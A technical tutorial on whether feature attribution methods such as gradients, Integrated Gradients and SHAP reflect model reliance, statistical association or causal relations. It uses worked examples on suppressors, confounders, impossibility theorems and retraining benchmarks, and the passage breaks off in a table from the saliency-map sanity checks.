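# Testing whether feature attributions reflect causal or spurious relations

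## What an attribution claims and how it can be spurious

Feature attribution methods explain single predictions of a machine-learning model. The model takes in a list of inputs, called features, and outputs a number, such as the probability of a disease. An attribution method then scores how much each feature contributed to that number. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the scores for a model f and an input x as a vector φ(f, x) with one entry per feature. People use these scores to debug models, to check whether a medical classifier responds to the disease or to something else in the picture, and sometimes to form hypotheses about the world.

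A case with two features fits on a page. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who takes a blood glucose test for diabetes after eating breakfast against the doctor's instructions. The reading follows a simplified equation:

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

G is the glucose reading, C is the carbohydrates in the breakfast, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients, and C has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. Bayes' rule gives the best possible predictor, whose log-odds of diabetes are 0.4·G − 0.16·C − 43.7. For a patient with G = 135 and C = 100, the predicted probability of diabetes is about 0.3%, because such a large breakfast nearly accounts for the reading by itself. An attribution for this patient consists of two numbers, one for glucose and one for breakfast.

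Attribution works the same way for an image, but with many more features. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) scaled chest X-rays to 224 × 224 pixels, so an attribution has a score for each of 50,176 pixels. That is too many numbers to read, so software displays them as a heatmap over the X-ray. Many of these X-rays show a small metal token, which the technician places in the corner to mark left and right, and which differs from hospital to hospital. If a pneumonia detector's heatmap highlights this token, it is not obvious what the viewer has learned.

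### Where the scores come from

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂x_j, usually without its sign. It measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For images, the result is called a saliency map. In the diabetes example, the gradient of the log-odds is 0.4 for glucose and −0.16 for breakfast for every patient. But a gradient only describes the effect of small changes around a given input. On the probability scale, the glucose gradient for the patient above is only about 0.001, because a small change in glucose barely moves a prediction that close to zero. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) reports the same problem with handwritten digits, where saliency maps went nearly blank on the images that the network classified most confidently.

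Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a reference input, the baseline x′, which might be a black image or an average patient. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up the gradients on the way:

IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_j dα

The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′). With the average patient as baseline (glucose 115, breakfast 60), glucose scores 0.4 × 20 = 8 and breakfast scores −0.16 × 40 = −6.4. Their sum, 1.6, is the difference between the two log-odds. In images, the factor in front of the integral is zero for a black pixel against a black baseline, so that pixel always scores zero, however the network uses it.

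A feature's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the average change in the prediction when that feature is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time. Two features, such as glucose and breakfast, have two orders. With nothing revealed, the probability of diabetes is 15%. Glucose alone raises it to 37%, breakfast alone leaves it at 15%, and both together lower it to 0.3%. Glucose therefore adds 22 points when it comes first and subtracts 15 when it comes second, for an average of about +4. Breakfast adds nothing when it comes first and subtracts 37 points when it comes second, for an average of about −18.

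The difficulty sits in the word "reveal". A model needs a value for every input, so somebody has to decide what stands in for the hidden ones. The figures above use values that fit what is already known about the patient. Another common choice draws them from a reference set without regard to the known features, and Sarpong and Commey note that the two choices agree only when the features are independent of each other. (Some variants consult an assumed causal graph instead.)

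So breakfast gets a much larger Shapley value than glucose, although breakfast has nothing to do with who has diabetes in this example.

### Three things a high score might mean

A high score can be read as a sign of *model reliance*, meaning that the trained model's output changes when the feature changes. It can also be read as a sign of *statistical association*, meaning that the feature, taken alone, carries information about the target in the data. The strongest reading is a *causal relation*, meaning that changing the feature in the world would change the target. Which of these matters depends on the reader's purpose. Reliance is enough for an auditor who wants to know what a model does, but not for a scientist who wants to learn about the world through the model. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) separate these two purposes in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine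 Learning* and criticize much of the field for confusing them.

The hospital tag shows how much these readings can differ. Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% carried a pneumonia label, with X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. A tag that identifies the hospital is therefore strongly associated with pneumonia. Ranking the pooled test images by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). But the relation is not causal, because swapping the tags would not change anyone's lungs.

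A feature's association with the label doesn't guarantee that a model relies on it either. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it classified 99.95% of the NIH test images correctly. It hardly needed the token, since on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. A pneumonia detector could therefore recognize the hospital from most parts of the image and ignore the token. Their paper includes heatmaps that highlight the token, but those come from the network that identifies hospitals, so they don't show what the pneumonia detectors used.

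A model can also rely on a feature that has no association with the target, because reliance is a property of the model and association is a property of the dataset. If a detector that did learn to use the tag is deployed at two hospitals with equal rates of pneumonia, its output still jumps when the tag changes, even though the tag now carries no information about disease. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example that needs only one dataset. Two features are exact copies of each other, the target is unrelated noise, and the model outputs the first feature minus the second, which is always zero on real data. Shuffling the first feature raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3, so by this measure the feature matters to the model, even though it has no connection with the target.

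### Confounders and suppressors

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables the analyst assumes influence which others. Two small graphs explain the tag and breakfast examples.

Hospital tag ← hospital → pneumonia label

The hospital is a *confounder*, a variable that influences both a feature and the target and so makes them correlate. The arrow on the right represents who gets an X-ray and how the images get their labels, not the hospital causing pneumonia. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the labelling software there counted a radiologist's mention of possible pneumonia as a positive case. The tag is a *spurious feature* because it predicts the label only through the confounder and how the data were assembled.

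Breakfast → glucose ← diabetes

Here breakfast is a *suppressor*, a feature unrelated to the target that a model uses to cancel noise in another feature. Glucose is a *collider*, a variable with two arrows pointing into it, and given a collider's value, its causes become informative about each other. A high reading is therefore weaker evidence of diabetes after a big breakfast. Apart from the constant, the predictor's log-odds equal 0.4 × (G − 0.4·C), where the term in parentheses is the glucose reading minus the part that breakfast added.

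The negative score for breakfast therefore accurately reflects the model's reliance on it. A reader who concludes that a carbohydrate-heavy breakfast protects against diabetes is mistaken, but Martin and Haufe argue that the reader could not have discovered this from the data or the model, because telling the two cases apart requires knowledge of the causal graph. Confounders and suppressors also call for different remedies. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature salience* that a model that relies on a confounder can fail when the confounding changes, while a suppressor often improves predictions. Removing every feature that has no association of its own with the outcome would therefore discard useful inputs.

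X-rays can also contain suppressors. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's scanners stored images with distinctive text and inverted colours, so air appeared white. If pneumonia had been equally common in the emergency department and on the wards (the actual rates were 32.8% and 41.1%), the text would have carried no information about disease. But a detector that relied on brightness would have needed the text to distinguish inverted images from normal ones.

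A *spurious attribution* is a high score for a feature that lacks the relation the reader takes the score to show. A high score for the tag can therefore be correct about the model but spurious if the reader takes it as a claim about pneumonia.

### What "causal" means for a pixel

A white patch in the lung is an effect of pneumonia, so adding one to a healthy person's X-ray would not make that person ill. Under the strict definition, almost no pixel has a causal relation to the diagnosis. Neither does the glucose reading, because diabetes raises glucose rather than the other way round.

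Authors who call image features causal use the word more loosely. Some mean that a feature affects the model's output, which is model reliance. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that many interpretability papers about causality study only such effects. Other authors mean that the disease or the depicted object itself produced the pixels, rather than that they entered the image some other way. Clark and colleagues use roughly this sense when they contrast chest tubes and radiographic markers with "actual disease biomarkers". The distinction is useful, though "substantive link" would be a better term than "causal". It also requires someone to identify which pixels belong to the disease, and Freiesleben and colleagues consider such translations between pixels and concepts notoriously hard to find.

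### "Unimportant" has several meanings too

Raskutti and colleagues find the same ambiguity in using attributions only to rule features out, which might seem safer. They define several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant and prove when some of them coincide.

| Sense | The feature is unimportant if | Agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | the model's output stays the same whatever value the feature takes | the conditional sense, if the features fix the outcome exactly and none is redundant (plus regularity conditions) |
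| Marginal | the feature alone carries no information about the outcome | the causal sense, if chance assigned the feature's values |
| Conditional | it adds no information to that in all the other features | the risk-based sense, under the conditions in the next row |
| Risk-based | the best model without it predicts as well as the best model with it | the conditional sense, if the class of models is rich enough and the loss rewards getting the whole distribution right |
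| Causal | setting it to another value leaves the outcome's distribution unchanged | the marginal sense, if chance assigned the feature's values |

These conditions are demanding, and ordinary data violate them. If a model averages two identical columns, each column is functionally important, but neither adds information to the other. If the outcome is 1 exactly when two independent coin flips differ, the two flips together determine the outcome, but neither alone carries any information about it. Under hidden confounding, one of the simulated settings in the paper, the affected features are causally unimportant but important in every other sense.

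In the pooled data, the hospital tag is marginally important but causally unimportant. It is probably close to unimportant in the conditional sense, since the hospital can be inferred from the rest of the image. Whether it is functionally important depends on the particular network that was trained.

Integrated Gradients gives zero to any feature the model ignores, but it can also give zero to a feature the model uses if positive and negative gradients along the path cancel. Shapley values can make the opposite error and credit a feature that adds nothing. In a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y, X₁ adds nothing to a model that already has X₃, yet a Shapley value built on prediction error credits X₁ for the orders in which it appears before X₃.

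### The logic of a retraining comparison

A heatmap that highlights the tag is thus compatible with several explanations, and inspecting the heatmap more closely will not show which is right. A *retraining comparison* is meant to distinguish them by training models that differ in one known respect and comparing their attributions on the same inputs. It has four steps.

1. Change one factor. From the same X-rays, build one training set in which the tag appears mostly on pneumonia cases and another in which it appears equally often on sick and healthy patients.
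2. Retrain. Use the same architecture and procedure for both sets, ideally with several random seeds each, to see how much attributions vary by chance alone.
3. Confirm that reliance changed, with a *behavioural check*, meaning a test of the models' outputs and not of their attributions. On X-rays where the tag no longer goes with disease, the model that leaned on it should lose accuracy and the other should not.
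4. Compare the attributions of both models on identical images.

The behavioural check is easy to skip, but it is needed to interpret similar heatmaps. If the two sets look alike, the attribution method may have failed, or the first network may never have learned to rely on the tag because it learned an easier cue. Only the networks' outputs can distinguish these cases. The images must also be identical, because a tag is a bright object with sharp edges and might get high scores with any network. When both networks are given the same images, any difference between the heatmaps has to come from the models.

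Even the evenly distributed tag is an imperfect control, because a network might use it as a suppressor, subtracting it from whatever it covers. Clark and colleagues, who designed a similar comparison using watermarks on photographs, therefore added a third training set with no mark. They also predict that when a mark always appears in the same corner, scores that track information will be about as high there when the corner is empty as when it is marked, because the mark's absence is as informative as its presence.

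If the outputs confirm that reliance changed, and the scores on the tag change with it, then the attribution method responds to reliance, at least for this kind of feature. This is not evidence about causes, since the tag causes nothing in either model's data. It may not help much in practice either, because a user normally has one model and one heatmap, and the difference only shows up in comparison with a specially trained second model.

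If the scores match even though the models differ in how much they rely on the tag, the scores must come largely from something the models share, such as the look of the image. A highlighted tag is then no evidence that a model relies on it, even if the attribution map looks plausible. If the scores differ between models whose outputs behave alike, either the behavioural check was too coarse or the attributions vary with the random seed, which is why the second step uses several seeds. A resampling check, which repeats the analysis on redrawn data or with new seeds, measures that variation but cannot replace the comparison between models. As Raskutti and colleagues note, a conclusion about importance can be perfectly stable and still concern the wrong notion of relevance.

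## Two features and a theorem: why one attribution is not enough

The breakfast example has an even simpler cousin, a linear model with two features, for which a reader can check every score by hand.

Let y be the target and n some noise, independent of each other and each with mean 0 and variance 1. The first feature is their sum, x₁ = y + n. The second feature, x₂, also has mean 0 and variance 1. It is independent of y but has correlation r with the noise. The model predicts y as w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, using the weights with the smallest mean squared error. At these weights the prediction has the same covariance with each feature as y itself does, which gives two equations:

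2·w₁ + r·w₂ = 1

r·w₁ + w₂ = 0

The solution is w₁ = 1/(2 − r²) and w₂ = −r/(2 − r²).

At r = 0.8, the weights are 0.74 for x₁ and −0.59 for x₂. x₂ gets a large weight even though it does not help predict y on its own. It contains information about the noise in x₁, which lets the model subtract part of that noise. The mean squared error is 0.50 with x₁ alone and 0.26 with both features. The size of the weight also depends on the units. If x₂ had a standard deviation of 0.4 instead of 1, its weight would be −1.47, twice the weight of x₁ in magnitude.

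At r = 0, the weights are 0.5 and 0. x₁ has the same covariance with y as before, and x₂ still has none. The only difference is that x₂ is no longer correlated with the noise, which is why its weight has dropped to 0. No bootstrap interval computed at r = 0.8 would account for this drop.

The old model also does badly on the new data, with an error of 0.96, compared with 0.50 for a retrained model and 1.00 for always guessing the average. x₂ improves predictions only while the noise keeps its structure, so a suppressor can fail in a new setting much as a confounder can.

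### Should importance require association?

The table shows how several methods score the two features at r = 0.8, assuming normal distributions. Scores that depend on the input are for x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, where the model predicts 0.15. SHAP is the most common family of Shapley-value methods. Its conditional version fills in hidden features with values that fit the known ones, while its interventional version fills them in without using the known ones.

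| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.74 | −0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients, average input as baseline | 0.74 | −0.59 |
| SHAP, interventional | 0.74 | −0.59 |
| SHAP, conditional | 0.32 | −0.18 |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error when the feature is shuffled) | 2.16 | 0.69 |
| Pattern (covariance of the feature with the model's output) | 1 | 0 |

Only the last method gives x₂ a zero. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that the others are unfit for most of what people want from them. They propose a minimum requirement, the *statistical association property*. A method has this property if a significant non-zero score for a single feature always implies that the feature and the target are statistically dependent. Such a method may still give zero to a feature that carries information about the target.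 The property doesn't concern causation, so the method could also give a significant non-zero score to the hospital tag, which predicts the pneumonia label in the pooled data.

Haufe and colleagues justify the requirement by how people use the scores. They think all these uses assume that a feature with a high score is associated with the target. A radiologist who sees a high score on tissue that has no link to cancer may reject a good model. A geneticist may spend a year on a gene that the model used only to correct for measurement noise, and a hospital may try to change a variable that has no effect on patients.

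Most popular methods fail the requirement. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023; XAI means explainable AI) derives formulas for a classification version of the two-feature problem. The suppressor gets a non-zero score from gradients, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance, both versions of SHAP, and LIME, which fits a small linear model around the input. It also appears in counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision. A few methods give it exactly zero, including Pattern and the M-plot, which shows the average prediction among cases that share a value of the feature.

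The methods that give zero all use the correlations in the data. A multivariate model can produce non-zero weights for at least two reasons, because it combines separate pieces of evidence and because it cancels noise. If x₁ and x₂ were independent, weights of 0.74 and −0.59 would mean that each feature contributed evidence of its own. The fitted function alone is not enough to distinguish this case from noise cancellation. Pattern distinguishes them by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the features, which in the example gives 1 and 0 at every value of r. Using the correlations does not guarantee a zero, however. Conditional SHAP uses them and still gives x₂ a non-zero attribution, because it also counts how much x₂ changes the prediction once x₁ is known.

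The usual tests of attributions have the same limitation. A "faithfulness" test removes or scrambles a high-scoring feature and treats a drop in accuracy as evidence that the score was right. Scrambling x₂ raises the error from 0.26 to 0.96, so a high score for x₂ easily passes the test.

The problem also occurs in non-linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example with two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a target that depends only on whether their signs agree. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where d is noise. The best classifier takes the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), and the gradient of this product with respect to x₃ is s₁ − s₂. If s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, the gradients for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are −1, 1 and 2, so the noise feature gets the largest score.

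Their remedy, PatternLocal, starts from a local linear explanation and regresses the features on its output, using the data points around the input. In their simulation, this reduced the average score of x₃ almost to zero. But their derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. Within a very small neighbourhood the features are nearly uncorrelated, so the correction would do little. The method therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to contain the noise structure.

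The same example shows a weakness in the association property. Neither sign alone helps predict whether the two agree, so x₁ and x₂ are each independent of the target, just as x₃ is. Read literally, the property rules out a non-zero score for any of the three features, including the two that PatternLocal correctly keeps. Haufe and colleagues mention discovering unknown genetic interactions as a use for attributions, but a gene that acts only through an interaction would fail their test. The property works for features that have an effect of their own. To handle interactions, it would need to cover groups of features, but x₃ would then be harder to exclude because it adds information once x₁ and x₂ are known.

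### The reply: the score is about the model

As in the breakfast example, the obvious reply is that the score is right about the model and wrong only as a claim about y. If x₂ rises by 1 and x₁ stays fixed, the prediction falls by 0.59, which matches the gradient. A score of zero would mislead an auditor about how the model uses x₂.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defended this kind of division of labour for Shapley values. They first tested a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set them to their average values one after another to see how quickly the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The conditional version can give credit to features that aren't inputs to the model, because they correlate with features that are. For instance, body mass index received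 conditional Shapley values in a mortality model that did not include it.

The result was the opposite for scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A sparse linear model tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional values spread the credit over the group, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40.

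So the choice depends on the question, but "true to the data" in this sense is still weaker than the association property. In the two-feature example, the conditional score for x₂ is −0.18, because x₂ lowers the prediction from 0.50 to 0.15 when it is added after x₁ and changes nothing when it is added first. The score also depends on x₁. If x₂ were 0, its interventional score would be zero, but its conditional score would be +0.12, because an average x₂ is evidence that little of x₁ is noise.

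Haufe and colleagues concede that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, but they object that this leaves the auditor's question open. If a hiring model has a non-zero weight on sex, its output may depend on sex, or the weight may remove sex-related variation from another feature so that the output no longer depends on sex. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example in which sex has the same role as breakfast. Sex shifts the normal level of a disease marker but not the risk of disease, and a clinician may mistake its high attribution score for a sign of risk.

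The second equation at the start, r·w₁ + w₂ = 0, expresses this. Its left side is the covariance between x₂ and the prediction. Editing x₂ alone changes the output, yet people with a high x₂ don't get higher or lower predictions on average. If r = 1, even changing the noise itself doesn't change the output, because x₁ and x₂ move together and their effects cancel. Haufe and colleagues take such cases as a reason to doubt that "using a feature" is a clear notion. It seems clear enough if one specifies the change, either editing one input or altering a shared source of several, but attribution scores rarely come with that specification.

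So the reply succeeds for a linear model, and the score measures exactly how much the model relies on a single input. But people mostly want attributions for nonlinear models.

### Completeness and linearity

Sarpong and Commey compare attribution methods mainly by axioms, which are properties that a method provably has for every model and dataset. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) centres on two of these axioms.

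*Completeness* requires the scores to add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baseline. In the two-feature example, 0.74 and −0.59 add up to 0.15, and the average prediction is 0.

*Linearity* applies to models that are sums of single-feature functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, and requires each feature's score to be the same as if its function were the whole model. Together, the two axioms determine every score in such a model. A feature's score is the value of its function at the input minus the average of that function over the baseline. Integrated Gradients (under mild smoothness conditions) and interventional SHAP satisfy both axioms.

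These properties are a common argument for preferring the two methods to plain gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same properties make the scores unreliable for telling whether a small change in a feature changes the output.

They set this up as a hypothesis test. A user sees only the scores for one input. The null hypothesis might be that the output stays constant while feature j moves within a distance δ of its current value, and the alternative that it changes by at least some amount ε. The user may choose between them with any rule based on the scores, including a randomized one. They judge the rule by its specificity, the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity, the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Each probability is the lowest over all models that fit the corresponding hypothesis.

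A user who ignores the scores and rejects with probability τ gets a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. The theorem states that if the class of possible models is rich enough, no rule based on complete and linear attributions can do better:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

It holds for any two kinds of local behaviour the user might want to distinguish, such as rising and falling.

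### The theorem in one dimension

With a single feature, completeness requires the score to be f(x) − f(baseline). In the example below, the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Each of the three models connects its points with straight lines and continues along its last line beyond 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
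| Dip | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Plateau | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The flat model and the dip both score zero, but the flat model's output doesn't depend on the feature, while the dip's output changes sharply with it. The plateau scores high, although small changes around the input don't affect its output. With Integrated Gradients, the dip scores zero because of the cancellation along the path described earlier, but the scores in the table hold for any method that satisfies completeness.

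The general proof uses the same trick. It fixes any behaviour for the model within the window around the input, then adds a straight piece outside the window and tilts it until the score reaches any chosen value. SHAP usually takes the training data as its baseline, so tilting the function anywhere that has data changes the average and therefore the score. Linearity extends this to models with many features, because feature j's score depends only on the part of the model that belongs to feature j. So for every score and every local behaviour, some model has both. A user who looks only at the score must treat a model that fits the null hypothesis exactly like one that fits the alternative, so the sum of specificity and sensitivity can't exceed 1.

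So a SHAP value of zero on the hospital tag would not show that a pneumonia detector ignores the tag. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that drew this kind of conclusion, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

### How far the theorem reaches

The first assumption is easy to meet. The feature must vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must have some weight outside the window, for which one training example is enough. According to the paper, similar results should hold for discrete features with more than a few values. The second assumption, which matters more, is that the class of models includes functions with any of the local behaviours in question and simple straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet it, since networks with the common ReLU activation are made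 of linear pieces. Linear models don't meet it, and for them the attribution reveals the weights.

The theorem also doesn't cover conditional SHAP, which violates its linearity condition. In the two-feature example, the model is a sum of separate parts, so linearity would require a score of −0.59 for x₂, but the conditional score is −0.18 and changes with x₁. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for conditional SHAP but leave the proof to future work.

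A more serious limitation is that specificity and sensitivity refer to the worst model in the class. Training might rarely produce a function like the dip, so the theorem doesn't rule out that SHAP works well in practice, even though nothing guarantees it.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence against it. One is a calculation for a small family of models, a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For n = 2 and an input of 1, the slope is 2a − 1. If the baseline has mean 0 and mean square 0.75, a complete method gives the score a/4 − 1. For the roughly 31% of models with a between 0.5 and 4, the score is negative even though the output is rising. Across the settings they consider, the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

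The other evidence comes from experiments on trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets, with different random seeds. For 20 test examples per network, one feature at a time was shifted by up to 10% of its range, and the variation in the output was recorded. The test was whether the size of the attribution identified the features with a large effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

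The tabular results are more damaging, because the simpler methods could answer the question there. For images, each "feature" was a single pixel, and each test averaged over a sample of ten. A single pixel rarely affects a network's output much, so the experiment doesn't settle whether a heatmap can reveal reliance on a whole patch, such as a metal token.

### When a gradient is enough, and when to query the model

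The theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they are not complete. In the table above, the gradients at 1 are 0, 10 and 0, which correctly describe the effect of small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in a small enough window, the gradient perfectly distinguishes features with a negligible effect from those with a larger effect, while complete and linear methods still do no better than guessing.

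How small the window has to be depends on how sharply the model bends, which the gradient doesn't measure. A function can be flat at the input and rise steeply right next to it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) turned this worry into a more general result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if the models consistent with it are less able to fit random labels than the full set of models that were possible before. A gradient is informative if the model is known to be linear, because the output and the gradient at one point then determine the whole function. It is no longer informative if the model may also have tiny, steep wiggles, because the gradient might reflect only a wiggle.

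Gradients are also uninformative when the model can be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative when the model can be a decision tree of any depth. Gradients become informative if the model's slopes and curvature are limited enough, and SHAP does if the trees are shallow enough. A gradient always gives the correct slope at one point, but without such limits it implies nothing about the model's behaviour elsewhere, even very close by. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose how smooth or simple their model is, or give explanations that hold for a whole region around the input.

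Someone with access to the model can also query it directly instead of using an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse the simplest way to do this, which is to change the feature at random within the window, run the model each time, and conclude that it is sensitive to the feature if the output ever changes. This test never reports an effect that isn't there, and with enough runs it almost certainly detects a real one, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. A dozen runs may be enough for a single feature, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, they estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to have a better than 90% chance of detecting a 1% change in the output from a 5% change in the pixels.

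Someone who already suspects the hospital tag can more easily paste the other hospital's tag into a few hundred X-rays and compare the predictions. A retraining comparison needs this kind of behavioural check anyway. Heatmaps are more appealing when nobody knows what to suspect, but in that case a blank region in a SHAP map is a weak reason to leave that region untested.

However, queries only show how a model relies on its features. Querying the two-feature model returns the weights 0.74 and −0.59, but doesn't reveal that x₂ is a suppressor. We need a sample of data to see that x₂ is uncorrelated with y.

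## Same images, different labels: changing the training task

Bilodeau and colleagues tested attributions one pixel at a time, but people who read heatmaps look at whole objects. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, ran a retraining comparison with whole objects. Their dataset, BAM, has 100,000 photographs of scenes, each with an object pasted in at a random position. It combines ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, with ten kinds of scene, such as bamboo forests and bedrooms, and has 1,000 images for each combination. The objects are a third to half the size of the scene.

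Every image has two correct labels, an object such as "dog" and a scene such as "bamboo forest". Because every object appears equally often in every scene, knowing one label doesn't help predict the other. Yang and Kim trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Both networks had the same architecture and started from the same weights, pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

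For the behavioural check, they removed either the object or the scene from the test images. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Test images | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |

The object network is lost without the object. The scene network gains 1.5 points, presumably because the objects had covered part of the scene.

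The scene network still responds to objects. Removing the object made it more confident on most of the images it classified correctly, so an attribution score of exactly zero for the object would misrepresent the network's reliance on it. Yang and Kim assume only that objects matter more to the object network than to the scene network, and they test whether attributions on identical images show the same ordering.

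### The model contrast score

To compare two maps, Yang and Kim rescale each one to run from 0 to 1 and average the scores inside the object's outline. They then average over all images that the network classifies correctly, which gives one number G per network:

model contrast score = G(object network) − G(scene network)

In an invented example, an object covers four pixels. Method A gives these pixels 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in the object network, an average of 0.6, and 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 in the scene network, an average of 0.2. A second image has averages of 0.5 and 0.3 respectively, so G is 0.55 for the object network and 0.25 for the scene network, and the contrast is 0.30. Method B has a G of 0.70 for the object network and 0.66 for the scene network, so its contrast is 0.04. Someone who saw only the object network's maps would probably prefer method B because it highlights the object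 more strongly.

A low score in the scene network would not be enough on its own, because a method that assigned zero to every pixel would never wrongly highlight an object. The contrast for that method would also be zero.

Among the pixel-based methods, GradCAM had the highest contrast over 10,000 images. It uses the network's last convolutional layer, where each channel responds to some visual pattern. It weights the channels by how strongly the class score depends on them and produces a coarse map of where the important patterns occur. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, came second, ahead of the plain gradient. Guided Backprop tended to give similar maps for different networks. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU unit on the backward pass, which makes the maps crisp.

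One method, TCAV, scored slightly higher than GradCAM. It looks for a direction in the network's internal activations that separates images with dogs from images without, and measures how the class score responds to it. It gives a score to the concept "dog" and none to pixels, so it isn't strictly a feature attribution. (Kim is also one of its inventors.)

The methods rank differently depending on the test. Yang and Kim also tested, for the scene network alone, whether a region scores lower with a pasted object than with the original scene. GradCAM and the plain gradient did best on this test, although the plain gradient had a low contrast between networks. In another test, they adjusted a dog-shaped patch until adding it hardly changed the network's output. Most methods other than GradCAM and the plain gradient still raised the region's score by more than 10% in over 80% of the images, and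 Integrated Gradients clearly highlighted the dog.

That last result may be less bad than it looks, because Yang and Kim kept only positive scores. If some of the dog's pixels raise the output and others lower it by the same amount, a method can score both correctly, and the map will still highlight the pixels that raise it.

### A dog in one to ten scenes

Swapping object labels for scene labels is a drastic change. In a graded version, Yang and Kim trained ten networks on scene labels and varied only how many of the ten scene types contained a dog. One network was trained on images where dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, so a dog was enough to identify the scene. The tenth was trained with dogs in every scene type, so a dog's presence did not help identify the scene. As a behavioural check, they measured accuracy on bamboo forests with and without the dog.

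| Scene types with a dog | With the dog | Without the dog | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 78% | 19 |
| 2 | 98% | 77% | 21 |
| 3 | 96% | 81% | 15 |
| 4 | 95% | 75% | 20 |
| 5 | 96% | 78% | 18 |
| 6 | 95% | 81% | 14 |
| 7 | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 8 | 93% | 93% | 0 |
| 9 | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 10 | 95% | 93% | 2 |

The contrast scores of TCAV and GradCAM followed these drops closely. The other methods' scores changed much less, and Guided Backprop showed the dog's edges for all ten networks.

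The drop stays between 14 and 21 points for one to six scene types and disappears from seven on, which looks more like a step than the general decrease Yang and Kim describe. So the experiment mainly tests whether a method can distinguish the six networks that use the dog from the four that don't, and it is a weak test of finer differences.

The row for nine scene types shows why the behavioural check matters. In that training set, the absence of a dog strongly indicated the one remaining scene type. If the network had relied on this, removing the dog from a bamboo forest should have lowered its accuracy, but it didn't. An experimenter who looked only at the training data would have expected some reliance and might have blamed the attribution method for not finding it.

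### Shuffled labels and random weights

The most extreme way to change the task is to shuffle the labels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. The networks memorized the random labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on their training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. The researchers then compared these networks' attributions with those of networks trained on the true labels, using the same test images. They argue that if a method gives the same explanation when diagnoses are randomly assigned to CT scans, it cannot be explaining how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

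Their companion test needs no training. It replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down to the input, and compares the attributions after each step. For a large image classifier this took 17 steps. The two tests gave similar results:

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes |
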